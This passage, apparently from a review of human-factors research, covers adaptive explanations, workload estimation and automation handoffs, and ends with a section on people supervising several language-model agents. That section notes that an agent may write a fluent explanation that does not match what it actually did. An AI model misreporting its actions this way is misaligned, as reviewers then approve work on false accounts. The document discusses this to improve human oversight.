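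This is the only one of these methods that accounts for the work people do when they get no explanation. It calculates when to explain, but whether it lowers real people's workload is a separate question. It is also meant for passengers, who seldom have to watch many vehicles at once. If the model overestimates how familiar operators are with a manoeuvre, it leaves out explanations they need, and they spend time searching for the reason themselves.

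A bigger problem for monitoring is that an operator who has not noticed drone 4 turning back does not look for a reason. The system would then give no explanation, even if the platform is now unguarded. Designers adapting the method for operators would have to add a penalty for missed events.

### Matching the detail to estimated workload

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, had a robot estimate its partner's workload and shorten its explanations as the estimate rose. Participants controlled a character that searched a simulated disaster area for victims together with the robot. The thesis calculates the estimate in stages, which combine into one formula:

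workload = (0.1 × time occupied) + (0.4 × task switching) + (0.25 × severity) + (0.25 × time pressure)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Time occupied is the share of the current minute in which the robot has seen the person working. Task switching is the number of tasks divided by the elapsed time. Severity is 1/3 for walking, 2/3 for clearing an obstacle and 1 for rescuing a victim. Time pressure rises steadily but falls by 0.1 whenever the team rescues a critically injured victim.

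| Estimated workload | What the robot adds to its suggestion |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Its confidence, the main reason and what would happen otherwise |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | Its confidence and the main reason |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Its confidence |
| Above 0.75 | Nothing |

Suppose time occupied is 0.5, task switching 0.4 and time pressure 0.6. While the person walks, the workload estimate is 0.44 and the robot gives its main reason. Once the person picks up a victim, the estimate rises to 0.61 and the robot leaves the reason out, although carrying someone along a clear path may take less thought than searching.

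Thirty people took part, half with the adaptive robot and half with one that chose its explanations at random. Those with the adaptive robot ignored fewer of its suggestions (16% against 29%, p = .02) and trusted it more (p = .04). The teams' rescue scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that following more suggestions helped.

NASA-TLX scores were 54.2 with the adaptive robot and 49.0 with the random one. The difference was not significant (p = .20), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points lower with the adaptive robot to 13 points higher. This result does not support the idea that adapting the detail reduced workload. Comparing the adaptive robot with one that always gave short explanations would have been more informative, since a designer is unlikely to choose explanations at random.

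The robot's workload estimates did not match what people reported. Among the 15 people with the adaptive robot, the correlation between estimated and reported workload was −0.1. With so few people, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.4, but even 0.4 would be weak. Lei suggests that the robot's formula did not reflect how people experienced the tasks. For instance, a person waiting for an obstacle to disappear may be idle while the formula rates the task as fairly severe. Also, the robot could observe people only when it was near them.

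A system that measures workload by counting actions would classify an operator as idle if they sat still to compare two difficult plans, and would send its longest explanation at the worst time. It would classify an operator clicking through routine messages as busy, and would leave out reasoning they had time to read.

A system can delay explanations according to their deadlines without estimating the operator's workload. Suppose drone 4 can stay for ten minutes and a replacement takes four minutes to arrive. The operator must decide within six minutes, so the system can hold the explanation for a few minutes while they finish with another alert. When several explanations are waiting, it shows the one with the nearest deadline first. This rule fails when an agent gets a deadline wrong, but the operator can check a deadline more easily than the system can check the operator's workload. The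 experiments described here did not test this rule.

### When automation takes over part of the work

A system can take over some of the operator's tasks instead of shortening its explanations. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who each completed four ten-minute sessions. The aviators had to keep a moving circle on a target, respond to warning lights, set radio frequencies and balance fuel tanks at the same time. When a computer model's estimate of their workload crossed a threshold, automation could take over one of these tasks.

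In the voluntary sessions, the system suggested a handoff and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, the system took or returned the task without asking. The researchers tested both kinds of session with each of two displays. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, and it let aviators change some of the system's settings. The opaque display had no panel.

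Vogl and colleagues conclude from a combined analysis of ratings, task performance and bodily signals that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, and transparency on demand. The averages in the same report do not fit the recommended default. In the table, the efficiency and warning-light scores are not reversed, so higher is better.

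| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The NASA-TLX scores barely differ between the transparent and opaque displays. The report attributes the rise in workload to poorer multitasking and monitoring with the transparent display, but the average scores for both were better with that display. The summary also says projection was better with the opaque display, but the aviators scored much higher on projection with the transparent one. Unless the published averages contain an error, they do not support the claim that transparency made the work harder.

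The evidence for voluntary handoffs is more consistent. With either display, aviators understood the situation better when they decided on each handoff themselves (p < .001). Part of this difference may come from the questions, since one asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. Deciding on each handoff did not reliably change workload overall (p = .205), although 24 participants may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

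For an operator with twelve agents, this is a reason to let the system propose taking over a task, as long as someone can answer in time. During a burst of twelve messages, a request for permission adds one more, so the operator could agree beforehand which routine tasks the system may take over without asking.

### Supervising several language-model agents

People increasingly supervise language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing software or preparing a purchase. These agents may show a plan, keep a record of their steps and ask for approval before an important action. Someone who runs five of them at once has much in common with the operator on the coast. Few studies have measured the workload of this kind of review, and none of the experiments above involved it, so whether their findings apply to it is open to argument.

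The same capacity calculation should apply to several agents, because it depends only on how often requests arrive and how long they take. Traces add to delays because their length varies so much. Suppose five agents together send 30 approval requests an hour. Twenty-seven take 10 seconds to check, and three come with long traces that take 6 minutes. They fill 37.5% of the hour, the same as if every request took 45 seconds. But with random arrivals, the average wait is about 87 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds if every request took 45, because short requests wait behind the long ones. Letting the reviewer set a long trace aside and clear the short requests first would remove much of the delay.

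Waiting is often less harmful for coding agents than it is on the coast. A coding agent paused for approval wastes time, but it does not run out of fuel, and the code it wants to change usually stays the same. A designer can then collect requests and show them when the reviewer finishes another task. This does not work for agents that keep working while they wait or that deal with live systems, because the damage may happen before a delayed review.

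The attention-switching problem in the swarm study probably applies here too, although there is no map. A reviewer may have to compare an agent's summary with the files the agent changed, the commands it ran and the original request. Showing each reason beside the change it refers to is the closest equivalent of a label beside a drone. The reviewer also has to remember what each agent was asked to do, which is harder with five unrelated projects than with twelve drones on one mission.

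The most worrying similarity is that people tend to accept a confident but false report. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not match what it did. If an agent asks to delete "temporary files", the reviewer needs the list of files more than a better explanation of why deletion is safe. As with drone 4's video, the evidence should come from the system itself and be one click away from the request.

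An experiment could test these arguments by having the same people review work from one, three and six agents. The total number of requests should stay the same in some sessions and rise with the number of agents in others, to separate the effort of switching between agents from the effort of reading more. Some requests should arrive in bursts, and some should contain planted errors that appear in the files but not in the agent's explanation. Participants should also have other work to do during the sessions, because people who run several agents rarely have nothing else to attend to.
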